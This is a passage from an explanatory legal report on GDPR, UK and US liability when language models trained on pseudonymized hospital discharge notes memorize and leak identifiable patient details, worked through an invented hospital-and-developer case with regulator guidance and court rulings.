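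Hamburg is right that a correct output does not prove that a model stored a fact, because some text is predictable. But Cooper and colleagues accounted for predictability by comparing against new text, and the remaining excess of long matches can only come from something the parameters retained. A compressed photograph also consists of numbers that mean nothing until software decodes them, but that does not make it anonymous. The EDPB asks what someone can get out of a model, which fits the evidence better than Hamburg's focus on the form in which the model stores information.

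The disagreement matters most in practice for open-weight models. If a downloaded model contains no personal data, a person who only stores a copy has no duties under the GDPR. Under the EDPB's test, everyone who uses a copy that leaks personal data may have such duties.

### How France assesses a model

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) asks every developer that trains a model on personal data to analyze whether the GDPR applies to the model and document the answer. The developer first uses a list of warning signs to decide whether to test the model by attacking it. A single sign is sometimes enough to require an attack test, but the absence of all of them proves nothing. The table applies most of the signs to the invented company, assuming it fine-tuned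 a general language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Warning sign on the CNIL's list | The invented company's file and model |
|---|---|
| Precise or identifying training data | Month of admission, postal area, diagnoses and free text |
| Rare or unusual records | Patients with illnesses that affect one person in a thousand |
| Exact or near duplicates | Histories pasted from one summary into the next |
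| Many parameters for the amount of data | Room for about 3.6 gigabytes, and a file of 0.6 gigabytes |
| Personal data used in fine-tuning | The discharge summaries, if they count as personal data |
| A function that produces text like the training data | Writing discharge notes |
| Published attacks on similar models | Long verbatim runs from Me-LLaMA, which trained on hospital notes |

The list also includes overfitting and training without privacy guarantees such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. Even without these factors, the company would have to run attack tests.

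The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. It gives the example of a hospital that trains a large language model on publicly accessible data and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymized medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public material but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and treat the reports as if simple attacks could extract them too, or keep testing to find out how exposed they are. Stopping saves work but commits the hospital to the stricter safeguards that confidential medical data require.

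The CNIL accepts that use of an AI system could fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it counts as personal data. Users must be unable to reach or copy the model, and access limits, changes to the output and security measures must make the likelihood of extracting personal data insignificant. The system's provider must always support this claim with attack tests. Developers who publish open weights cannot rely on this option for the published model, because anyone can run it without these protections.

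The CNIL also says developers should recheck their analysis as attack methods improve. If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the developer must stop further exploitation and consider whether a data breach has occurred. If the breach puts people at risk, the developer must notify the CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, it may also have to inform the people concerned. The CNIL can order the developer to retrain or remove the model. But a developer may escape liability if it documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable technical advance made the extraction possible, and it responded properly.

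### The hospital group's file in Lyon

Suppose again that the invented hospital group is in Lyon. The discharge file is still personal data for the group, because the group keeps the key to the codes. The group must tell patients about the company and needs an exception under Article 9 to share their records, even if the company has no way to identify anyone.

The file may not be personal data for the company when it arrives. The company has no access to the codes, and if it keeps the file on a closed system and gives nobody else access, it can argue under SRB that the data is not personal in its hands. The detail in the summaries makes that argument doubtful, but a regulator would have to show that identification was reasonably likely.

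Once the company puts the model on a public web page, the patients' colleagues, neighbors and relatives can query it, and they know things about the patients that the company does not. If ordinary prompts produce real notes, the company has made patients' information available to people who can recognize them. The model then fails the EDPB's test, and the training records are hard to describe as anonymous for the company, because it has passed on part of their content.

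The man's recognition of his colleague is evidence of this change but did not cause it. The legal test is what people are reasonably likely to be able to do, so the model contained personal data from the day an ordinary user could extract a recognizable note, even if nobody had yet done so. The company could hardly call the leak unforeseeable, since researchers had been extracting training text from language models since 2020. Who must compensate the woman is a separate question, because a party can hold personal data without being at fault for the leak.

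Article 4(1) covers any information about an identifiable person, whether or not it was personal data when the company received it. The company could still object, weakly, that the file was anonymous when the company used it and that the EDPB's opinion covers only models trained on personal data. Neither the opinion nor the SRB ruling settles the point, because the EDPB wrote its opinion nine months before the ruling, and the ruling concerned written comments.

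The Commission's proposed definition would make the objection much stronger. The company cannot identify the woman by its own means, and under the proposal it would not matter that a later recipient can. The proposed wording does not settle whether a user of a web page counts as such a recipient. If so, the company could keep offering a model that reveals patients to people who know them while maintaining that it holds no personal data. The member states' version keeps the current definition, so a regulator could still take into account what the man at the web page knew.

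## Who must pay or answer under EU and UK law when a person is identified?

A patient identified through a released model can complain to a data protection regulator or sue for compensation. A regulator can fine an organization and order it to change what it does, but the patient gets none of the money. *Health data* (2026), from France's regulator, the CNIL, explains that the CNIL has no power to compensate people who complain to it, so she has to go to court for that. Both routes first require working out which organization was responsible for which step, which the GDPR does by assigning roles. The UK's version has the same roles and much the same rules on compensation. Rulings of the EU's Court of Justice since the end of 2020 don't bind UK courts, though judges may take them into account.

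### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

A processor handles personal data on a controller's instructions. Organizations that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers. An organization's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it, so a processor that starts using a hospital's records for its own product becomes a controller for that use. The EDPB cites a ruling that a party can be a joint controller without access to the personal data, so a company that trains its model inside a hospital's secure data environment can be a controller of those records even if it never takes a copy.

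Tonekaboni and colleagues work out the roles for six hypothetical cases.

| What happens | Main controller | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| A public image generator produces a near-copy of a patient's brain scan | The company that trained and released it | A separate company offering the model as a service may be a controller for the outputs |
| A public note generator returns text close to a real note | The company that trained it and offers it | None named |
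| A hospital's writing assistant puts another patient's name into a chart | The hospital, even if a vendor did the fine-tuning | The vendor is a processor or joint controller |
| A hospital's assistant reconstructs a rare patient's treatment | The hospital, if it decides why and how to use the tool | The developer is a processor or joint controller, depending on its influence over training and design |
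| A researcher infers that a known patient's tissue slide was in a cancer model's training data | The model's provider | A company that offers the model shares responsibility if its system exposes the clues |
| A hospital contributes old research records to a commercial model | The hospital | Developers are controllers or joint controllers if they set the training objectives |

In the first five cases, the main controller is whoever made the model available to others. The second case is closest to the invented one, but Tonekaboni and colleagues name no role in it for the hospital that supplied the notes. The Court of Justice's 2019 *Fashion ID* ruling suggests one. An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, and the Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By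 the same reasoning, the invented hospital group is responsible for sending the file and for the detail it left in, but not for the training, unless it helped decide what the model was for. A hospital that specifies the product or takes a share of the revenue would find it hard to deny helping to decide that.

Users usually count as recipients, with no duties of their own. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activity, so it probably doesn't apply to the man who recognized his colleague. If he posted the note on a public page with her name, he would probably become a controller.

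### When a developer learns late that it is a controller

If data that a developer accepted as anonymous prove identifiable, the developer has usually met none of a controller's duties. It has no legal ground for using the records and no exception for health data, and it has not informed the patients.

How serious the consequences are for the developer depends on when the data became identifiable. If the records were anonymous at first and became identifiable later, which the EDPB accepts can happen, the developer can argue that its duties began only then. If they were never anonymous, the developer has been a controller, and has been breaking the law, since it received them.

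The difference also affects fines. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that regulators may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*). Not knowing the law is no excuse, because a controller is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. A developer has a good defense if it commissioned a competent identification test, kept the results and saw no warning sign. Relying on the word "anonymous" in a contract is a poor defense, particularly if the developer's engineers had read the research on extraction.

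It is hard for the company to put things right afterwards because it can't write to patients whose names it doesn't have. The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify people, but a patient who wants her record found can supply the details herself. The woman in the invented case would have to tell the company more about her hospital stay so that it could find and delete her record.

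Two French cases from 2026 show what happens when a claim of anonymity fails. In February the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld fines on three companies of the Cegedim group, which ran databases of health data from doctors and pharmacies. The fines were 800,000 euros for GERS, 200,000 for Santestat and 800,000 for Cegedim Santé (HSF Kramer, *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation*, 2026). The companies argued that they held only coded, anonymous data, but the records contained age, sex, illnesses and treatments, with the date and sometimes the exact time of a consultation or purchase. According to Inside Privacy's *France's highest administrative court upholds CNIL's standard on anonymization* (2026), the court accepted that ordinary spreadsheet software and the companies' own code lists were enough to connect codes with patients, and held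 that it did not matter whether the companies had ever tried. The Conseil d'État's own digest (2026) states the rule in the same terms as the Breyer ruling, so pseudonymized data stay personal unless the risk of identification is insignificant.

In May the CNIL fined IQVIA Operations France 5 million euros, in a case separate from Italy's fine on IQVIA. The company ran two health data warehouses, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors, which together covered tens of millions of people. IQVIA had always accepted that the data were personal and had obtained the CNIL's authorization for both warehouses. After the Court of Justice's SRB ruling on coded data, it argued that the data were anonymous.

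The CNIL disagreed because every patient had a permanent identifier, the records were detailed and outsiders could combine them with public information. Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026) reports that the CNIL showed how someone could identify a patient with a rare disease within minutes from public social media posts, which is close to the invented case. IQVIA's contractual ban on re-identification did not change the result. The SRB ruling did not help IQVIA either, because Deloitte had only received coded comments, whereas IQVIA had chosen, contracted or instructed the firms that coded the data. The CNIL treated everything from the pharmacy counter to the warehouse as one chain serving IQVIA's purpose, so it held that IQVIA was a controller from the moment of collection.

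Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, criticizes the decision for not assessing how likely IQVIA was to use the means it had of identifying people, and expects that the UK's regulator would have done so. The fine was for failures in handling personal data, not for mislabeling it. IQVIA had broken the terms of its authorizations on security and patients' rights, none of the four pharmacies inspected had told customers about the transfers, and pharmacy software sent customers' data to IQVIA even when they had refused. IQVIA's defense was that the data was anonymous, in which case these duties would not have applied.

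Both cases were about databases, and no comparable European decision is known about a trained model that identified a patient. The invented company's position is somewhere between Deloitte's and IQVIA's. If it merely accepted a file that the hospital group had prepared, its position is closer to Deloitte's. If it told the group which fields to extract and how to code them, the CNIL's reasoning would make it responsible for the file even before receiving it.

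### Suing for compensation

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who has suffered damage because of an infringement can claim compensation from the controller or processor. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that compensation requires an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. People other than patients can also claim. For example, a daughter may have a claim if a parent's discharge summary mentions her addiction and people can recognize her. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so it covers a dead patient's record only as far as the record identifies living people.

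Any controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage it causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. As Conflict of Laws' *One two three fault* describes, the Court of Justice held in case C-667/21 that a controller's liability depends on fault, but that courts must presume fault unless the controller disproves it. In C-340/21, hackers had stolen data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published them online. The Court ruled that the agency did not avoid liability merely because criminals had done the damage. The agency had to show that no breach of its own duties had caused the harm, and it had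 to prove that its security had been adequate. The Court also held that the successful attack did not by itself prove that the security was inadequate.

Under these rulings, the invented company could not defend itself just by showing that a user typed the question. It would have to show either that it tested for memorization and took suitable steps against it, or that the leak would have happened anyway. The second defense might work if the model had guessed the psychiatric stay from general patterns. The company, which holds most of the evidence, would need to show that the note did not come from the woman's record.

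Where several parties are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for all of it. Suppose a court awards the woman 5,000 euros and finds both the hospital group and the company responsible. She can collect the whole sum from either. If the hospital group pays and its share of the responsibility is 20 percent, it can recover 4,000 euros from the company. Full liability protects her if the company is bankrupt or abroad, but leaves the hospital group to bear whatever it can't recover.

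The rule applies only if both took part in "the same processing", which the two sides would dispute. The hospital group would cite *Fashion ID* to argue that its own processing ended when the file arrived and that publishing a model was a separate act. The woman could reply that the file was made to train the model, so preparing and sending the file and training and releasing the model were all parts of one operation. In the IQVIA case, the CNIL treated the processing as a single chain, which supports her somewhat, but there one company had set up the whole chain.

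Even if the hospital group won that argument, it could still owe her compensation for its own infringement. If it sent the records without a valid exception for health data, or left in more detail than the project needed, the leak resulted from that choice. The hospital group would argue that it could not have foreseen a company putting the model on an open web page. That defence would be stronger if the contract had forbidden it.

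### Is fear of being identified enough?

The woman in the invented case has a straightforward claim because a colleague has read about her psychiatric history. Most of the other 200,000 patients can claim only that the model might reveal them. Whether they can get compensation for that depends on what the Court of Justice accepts as non-material damage, meaning harm other than financial or physical loss.

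In *Österreichische Post*, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings, and one man was offended by the party it assigned him. The Court held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but also that harm need not reach any threshold of seriousness. Seven months later, in its ruling on the Bulgarian hack, the Court accepted that fear of misuse can by itself be non-material damage, the news agency Agence Europe reported. The national court must check that the fear is well founded.

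Later rulings involve facts closer to those of a model that may or may not have leaked personal data. Bristows' *GDPR more CJEU decisions on compensation for non material damage* describes a case in which a tax return containing details of disabilities and religious affiliation went to the wrong address. The claimants couldn't prove whether or how far strangers had read it. The Court held that their fear could still count as damage if they proved both the fear and its negative consequences. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), shop staff gave a customer's papers to another shopper and recovered them within half an hour. If nobody had looked at the contents, the risk of misuse was purely hypothetical and the customer could not claim compensation for it.

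According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the Court restated in March 2026 that loss of control over personal data counts as damage even without misuse, and that there is no minimum amount of harm, but that merely alleging fear is not enough. The GDPR's preamble, as quoted in the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), also lists unauthorized reversal of pseudonymization (the coding of records) among the kinds of damage a data breach can cause, alongside identity theft and loss of reputation.

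So a patient's fear of being identified can be enough if she can give a reason for it. The fear seems well founded if her note came out in response to an ordinary prompt and she has written about her illness online, even if no one is known to have made the connection. If her record is in the training file but has never appeared in any output, her case looks more like that of the recovered shopping papers. A patient will rarely know which situation she is in. The failed attacks on medical models would help the company here, and the membership results would help the few patients they single out with near certainty.

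German courts have differed within these limits. The Federal Court of Justice treats mere loss of control over personal data as damage. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that the court did so again in November 2025, for users of a music streaming service whose data had appeared on the darknet. In March 2026 a higher regional court ruled more narrowly in a dispute over unwanted marketing. It found no loss of control where the data were already public or misuse was not a realistic risk, according to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026).

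On the narrower approach, the woman could claim for the psychiatric stay but not for the illness and the night-time transfer, which she had written about herself. Her posts should not count against her in any other way. The Court of Justice has denied compensation to claimants whose own conduct caused their damage, but that ruling involved a man accused of signing up for newsletters to provoke infringements and sue.

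Compensation for loss of control alone is small. In a 2024 case over data scraped from Facebook, the German Federal Court of Justice suggested that about 100 euros would be reasonable. At that rate, compensating all 200,000 patients in the invented file would cost about 20 million euros, but each patient would have to prove their own damage. Compensation under Article 82 is meant to repair harm, not to punish, so a reckless developer owes no more than a careless one for the same harm.

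In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly counts distress as non-material damage. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a case about police officers' pension statements sent to old addresses, the Court of Appeal ruled that damage need not reach a threshold of seriousness and that fear of misuse can count if it is objectively well founded. Suing as a group is harder. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), the same court stopped a claim for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose records the Royal Free hospital trust in London had sent to DeepMind, Google's AI company. The court was not satisfied that every member had a viable case. Few patients will sue alone over a hundred euros, so a leak that slightly harms many people may cost a developer little in compensation.

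### What regulators can do to the model

A regulator's order can hurt a developer far more than small awards to patients can. Fines run up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (17.5 million pounds or 4 percent in the UK). In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB also lists measures such as temporarily limiting the processing and erasing the unlawfully used part of a data set. Where partial erasure is impossible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the whole data set, the model itself, or both. The regulator must weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of the measure, and it may accept retraining instead.

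The invented company could easily delete the 200,000 summaries from a folder. To remove their traces from the parameters, it would probably have to retrain from the version of the model it had before it used the hospital's file. If it had published open weights, the order would bind the company but would not remove the copies on other people's machines.

When one organization trains a model unlawfully and the same or another organization uses it, the EDPB distinguishes three scenarios.

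In the first, the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data. An order to delete the unlawfully processed data also stops the company from using those data in the running model. Without such an order, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests, a legal ground that requires weighing its interests against people's rights, the unlawful training counts against it.

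In the second case, someone other than the developer deploys the model. The deployer has to justify its own use and must have checked how the developer got the data, in particular whether the data came from a breach and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. A hospital that buys a high-risk AI system can't rely solely on the system's EU declaration of conformity. In that declaration the provider itself states that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat the statement as conclusive.

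In the third case, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, so neither the GDPR nor the earlier violation prevents anyone from running it.

In the third scenario, regulators can still act against the original training, and their measures can include erasing the model. This limits the incentive for developers to train on records they have no right to use, anonymize the model later and keep what it learned. The opinion also notes that national law can be stricter, as in Italy, where nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection rules. Still, buyers' interest in an anonymous model may protect patients more than the threat of erasure does.

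### Product liability and the AI rules

A patient might prefer to claim that the model is a defective product, since a manufacturer's liability does not depend on fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

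The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A leak discloses data without destroying or corrupting them, and the directive's preamble explicitly rules out liability for privacy infringements alone. The woman in the invented case could claim under the directive only if the exposure had made her ill and she had a diagnosis to prove it. A university that gives its model away as open-source software outside any commercial activity would not be liable under the directive. The directive does not bind the UK, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 is also limited to death, injury and damage to property.

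The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have fitted better because it covered any kind of damage that national law recognizes, including harm to privacy. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants in fault-based cases outside data protection law must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

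The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include clinical AI that counts as a medical device needing outside assessment, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. Tonekaboni and colleagues also find that it sets no threshold for memorization, reconstruction or membership inference. Neither a hospital nor its supplier can therefore cite a permitted leakage rate from the Act in a dispute over whether the supplier is at fault.

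### The UK offense of re-identification

In the UK, a person who re-identifies de-identified personal data can also be criminally liable. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offense to do this knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the controller that de-identified the data. Data are "de-identified" if nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information, which is close to the GDPR's idea of pseudonymized data. Continuing to use the data after an unlawful re-identification is a separate offense. The penalty is a fine but not prison.

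A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that the re-identification was necessary to prevent or detect crime, that the law required or authorized it, or that it was justified in the public interest. A reasonable belief that the patient or the controller consented is also a defense. Journalists and academics have a defense for work they intend to publish and reasonably believe serves the public interest.

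Section 172 gives researchers who test anonymization their own defense. They must be testing how well the de-identification works, must not intend to cause damage or distress, and must reasonably believe the test is in the public interest. They must also notify the regulator (the ICO) or the controller without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. A British team that ran an AI agent over published interview transcripts, as Lermen and colleagues did, would have to plan for that deadline before the first search, because the agent might name someone within minutes.

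No prosecution under section 171 is publicly known. The ICO has mostly prosecuted people, such as staff who look up records without permission, under section 170, which covers taking or disclosing personal data without the controller's consent. Re-identification is much harder to detect because it can be done on a private computer and leave no trace with the custodian. Prosecutors must also prove the accused's state of mind, and the accused may live abroad.

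An offense that is never prosecuted is a weak safeguard for a custodian. Like the court in Breyer, the EDPB normally disregards methods of identification that the law prohibits. It makes an exception where there is evidence that nobody effectively monitors or enforces the ban. Its guidelines do not bind the UK, but the reasoning holds there too. A contractual ban is weaker still, and the EDPB considers that it can only supplement technical protection.

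The man in the invented case would probably not be convicted if he asked for a sample note out of curiosity and recognized his colleague in it. If he had set out to learn what was wrong with her and wrote the prompt to match her, a prosecutor could argue that he re-identified her knowingly. If he passed the note around the office with her name on it, she could sue him for misuse of private information, whether or not he was a controller or had committed an offense.

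## Who must answer under US law?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so who must answer for an identified patient depends on which organization held her record and what it had promised. HIPAA binds health insurers, claims clearinghouses, most health care providers, and their "business associates", the contractors that handle identifiable records for them. The federal health department (HHS) and state attorneys general enforce HIPAA, but patients can't sue under it.

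### What a hospital has to know

A hospital that uses Safe Harbor must remove the listed identifiers and have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify a patient. HHS interprets actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" and gives four examples. In the first, a record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. In the second, a researcher who will receive the file has a relative in it and would recognize the relative's unusual series of operations. In the third, the hospital knows that the media covered a multiple birth in the file because it was so rare. In the fourth, someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify patients.

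A hospital could know about research on re-identification, including published extraction studies, and still release a file under Safe Harbor. HHS intended Safe Harbor to be a simple method, so a hospital needn't assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

The law is less clear if a tester shows the hospital a real discharge note reproduced by a model trained on the hospital's file. Tonekaboni and colleagues think such evidence could call the actual-knowledge condition into question, though they consider the law uncertain. The HHS examples suggest that a matching note without a name would not be enough to give the hospital actual knowledge, because it shows that the model retained a record but not that anyone can tell whose it is. If the tester also showed the hospital the patient's public post about the same illness and night-time transfer, the patient's case would be close to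 that of the reported multiple birth.

Even then, the knowledge would probably affect only later releases. The condition most naturally applies when the hospital decides that the file is de-identified, and the rule does not require a hospital to recall a file that met the standard at the time. A hospital that sends the company an updated file every month would have to remove more detail or stop sending the file.

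The hypothetical Ohio hospital group used Expert Determination, which has no separate actual-knowledge condition. The expert instead estimates whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone by combining the file with other reasonably available information. HHS rates clinical details as less risky than demographic ones because few people have access to a source that links clinical details to names. It also considers a source's price, noting that a voter list was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin.

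Both assumptions are weaker for patients who describe their illnesses online, now that searching for a person with an AI agent costs a few dollars. The phrase "anticipated recipient" is also a problem, because an expert who considered only the company's employees did not assess what a patient's colleagues could do with a public model. The hospital group could reply that the public received the model, not the file, and the HHS guidance doesn't address that argument. But the expert must document the analysis and the hospital must show it to HHS on request, so an investigator could at least find out whether anyone had considered the model.

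### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA's hold on the company depends on the form in which the hospital shares the records.

| Form of the records | What the hospital must remove | Required contract | Position of a recipient outside health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable records for a contractor's work | Nothing | Business associate agreement | HIPAA applies to it directly |
| Limited data set, for research, public health or health care operations | 16 direct identifiers, but dates, towns and ZIP codes can stay | Data use agreement that bans identifying patients | Bound by the contract |
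| De-identified records | 18 kinds of identifier, or whatever the expert requires | None | HIPAA doesn't apply |

A recipient has fewer duties when a file contains fewer identifying details. This makes sense if removing the details kept patients from being identified, but it leaves them with little protection if it didn't. The invented company can train on the file, sell it or publish a model, and HIPAA doesn't require it to test for memorization or report a leak. HIPAA also doesn't apply to the man who recognized his colleague.

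If the hospital group had sent a limited data set, the company would have had to promise not to identify patients and not to disclose the data beyond what the agreement allowed. Giving out real notes through a web page would break the second promise. The hospital group could sue for breach of contract. If it learned of a pattern of violations, it would have to get them corrected or stop sharing data.

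HHS also allows a hospital's contractor, or "business associate," to de-identify records if its agreement with the hospital authorizes this. With such a clause, a vendor that runs a hospital's note-writing software could de-identify the notes and then train its own model on them, with no further HIPAA duties for those notes.

HIPAA still applies when a hospital or its contractor trains a model on identifiable notes. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe an automatic completion that appears in the wrong patient's chart, and they treat it as a disclosure of protected health information. HHS could hold the hospital responsible for that disclosure, even though nobody broke into the system.

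### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known US lawsuit over hospital records and AI training arose from a December 2016 agreement between the University of Chicago and Google. The university gave Google the electronic records of all adults its medical center treated from January 2010 through June 2016, and Google used them to train models that predict readmissions and other medical events. The records contained diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020), they also contained dates of service and free-text notes. Another hospital in the same research shared neither dates nor notes.

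Google and the university called the records "de-identified" in their published study but a "Limited Data Set" in their agreement. Under HIPAA, a limited data set is still protected health information, unlike de-identified data. The agreement also prohibited Google from trying to identify any patient, according to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). The agreement gave the university a perpetual license to use the trained models for its own noncommercial research.

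Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued the university and Google on behalf of all the patients. He had carried a phone with Google apps, and he argued that Google could match the dates in the records with its location data, which showed which hospital buildings he had entered and when. He also argued that the university had not redacted the notes enough. One of its informatics officials had said at a Google conference that protecting anonymity in free text requires changing details such as age, not just deleting some. But Dinerstein did not allege that Google had identified anyone.

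The district court accepted that he could sue over a broken contract and an invasion of privacy, because he alleged that the university had disclosed his records without permission. The risk that Google might identify him would not have been enough. The court also rejected his claim that he had lost a royalty on his data, because a plaintiff must show his own loss, not just the defendant's gain. It then dismissed the case because his claims failed under Illinois law. For example, the hospital's admission form promised "all efforts" to protect his privacy, which the court found too vague to enforce. But the court held that a hospital's written promise to obey federal law can support a contract claim based on HIPAA, even though HIPAA itself gives patients no right to sue.

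In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that Dinerstein could not sue in federal court because he lacked standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent and that resulted from the defendant's conduct. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) reports that the court treated the match with location data as a hypothetical future harm. The court doubted that sharing anonymized information could amount to a public disclosure of private facts, and it held that a breach of contract without actual harm does not confer standing. It also noted that he had signed a form allowing research use of his records.

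According to the docket on PacerMonitor (2023), the appeals court changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of standing, so it did not decide whether the university had complied with HIPAA. The law firm Morgan Lewis concludes that a data holder is accountable only if there is bad intent or an actual bad act. That goes too far, because the court ruled on whether this patient had been harmed. A hospital that carelessly leaves a name in a note can harm a patient without any bad intent.

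### Feared and actual identification

Federal courts might divide the 200,000 patients in the invented file the way the Supreme Court divided the plaintiffs in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue for damages over those reports. The other 6,332 could not, because their reports had stayed in TransUnion's files.

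On this reasoning, the woman whose colleague read about her psychiatric stay has a concrete injury. A patient whose record the model retained but never produced probably does not, and neither does one whose nameless note appeared on a stranger's screen but was not recognized. This is stricter than EU law, which accepts a well-founded fear of misuse as damage. A US court can also dismiss patients' cases before they can make the company hand over the logs and test results that might show a leak.

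State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, so patients can sue there, but they may do no better. In Petta v. Christie Business Holdings (2025), a case about a data breach at a medical group, the Illinois Supreme Court held that an increased risk of misuse was not enough for a damages claim. Legislatures can make suing easier. Illinois lets people sue over the collection of their fingerprints without proper consent, and the Seventh Circuit has accepted that violation as an injury in itself. HIPAA and the Illinois law on patients' rights don't give patients a similar right to sue.

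A patient with a concrete injury must still find a legal claim that fits. The traditional claim for public disclosure of private facts usually requires that many people learn them, and here only one colleague did. Ohio's Supreme Court allowed a closer claim in Biddle v. Warren General Hospital (1999), which lets patients sue a hospital for disclosing medical information to a third party without authorization. The hospital group would reply that it disclosed only de-identified records, as HIPAA permits. The woman would have to show that her record was still identifiable when the group disclosed it.

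Her claim against the company is weaker because she was never its patient and it had promised her nothing. She could argue that the company was negligent in publishing the model without testing for memorization. But US courts often refuse compensation for negligence that causes only distress, and she would have to prove that the note came from her record.

### State laws on re-identification

Many federal and state laws treat data as de-identified once names, addresses and similar details are removed. Tovino (2022) points out that research on re-identification has undermined this approach. Newer state privacy laws add conditions on the data holder's conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed these conditions in a 2012 report, and California adopted a version of them.

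In California, data count as de-identified only if they cannot reasonably be linked to a particular consumer and the business holding them takes reasonable measures to prevent anyone from linking them to a person, commits publicly not to re-identify them, and requires every recipient by contract to follow the same rules. National Law Review's *Synthetic Data and the Illusion of Privacy* (2025) explains that the business must prove that it meets the standard, and that Colorado and Connecticut have similar rules. General privacy laws took effect in eight more states in 2025 and in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island in January 2026, and most use a similar definition.

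Under these conditions, the data's legal status depends partly on the holder's promises, so a company that breaks those promises can lose the exemption even if no one proves that it identified a person. But most of these laws also exempt records that a hospital has de-identified under HIPAA, and that exemption covers much of the data used in medical AI.

California also exempts such records, but has attached conditions since 2021. No one may re-identify them, or try to, except for a few purposes such as treatment, research or testing the de-identification under contract. Adding outside information to single out a person counts as re-identification. A contract to sell or license the records must state that they include de-identified patient information and that re-identification is prohibited. It must also bar the recipient from passing them to anyone not bound by equally strict terms. The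 contract rule applies if either party lives or does business in California. A re-identified record loses the exemption.

If the invented company does business in California and licensed the file, its contract with the Ohio hospital group had to contain these clauses. The company put a model on a public page, where it gives out real notes to users who have signed nothing. The hospital group could argue that this broke the clause on passing records along, though no court is known to have decided whether a model's output counts as such a disclosure. The ban might also apply to a man in California who wrote a prompt to find his colleague's note. It seems less likely to apply if he asked for a sample and happened to recognize her.

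Texas also prohibits re-identifying patients without any consent that the law requires.

California's general privacy law has applied more directly to models since January 2025, when its definition of personal information began to include information held in AI systems that can output it. A model that produces recognizable details about a patient could therefore contain personal information, which is close to the EU regulators' position. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. State rules in force since the same month require businesses to assess the risks before using personal information to train certain systems, such as those that make significant decisions about people. In July 2026, Connecticut began requiring companies to disclose in their privacy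 notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

The new duties, like the old ones, depend on whether the records are de-identified, because a developer that believes they are will report no personal information. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general can impose penalties of roughly $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if it was intentional. Patients can sue under the California privacy law only over certain data breaches, and nonprofit hospitals usually fall outside its definition of a business.

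Duffourc and colleagues note that legislators wrote the US state privacy laws, like the GDPR, before they had models such as ChatGPT in mind. Contracts therefore matter more for hospitals than one would expect from the statutes alone. But *Dinerstein* gives hospitals little reason to be strict about these contracts. In that case, a contractual ban on identifying patients helped make the feared harm seem remote, even though no one had to check whether Google complied.

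### Can the FTC order a model deleted?

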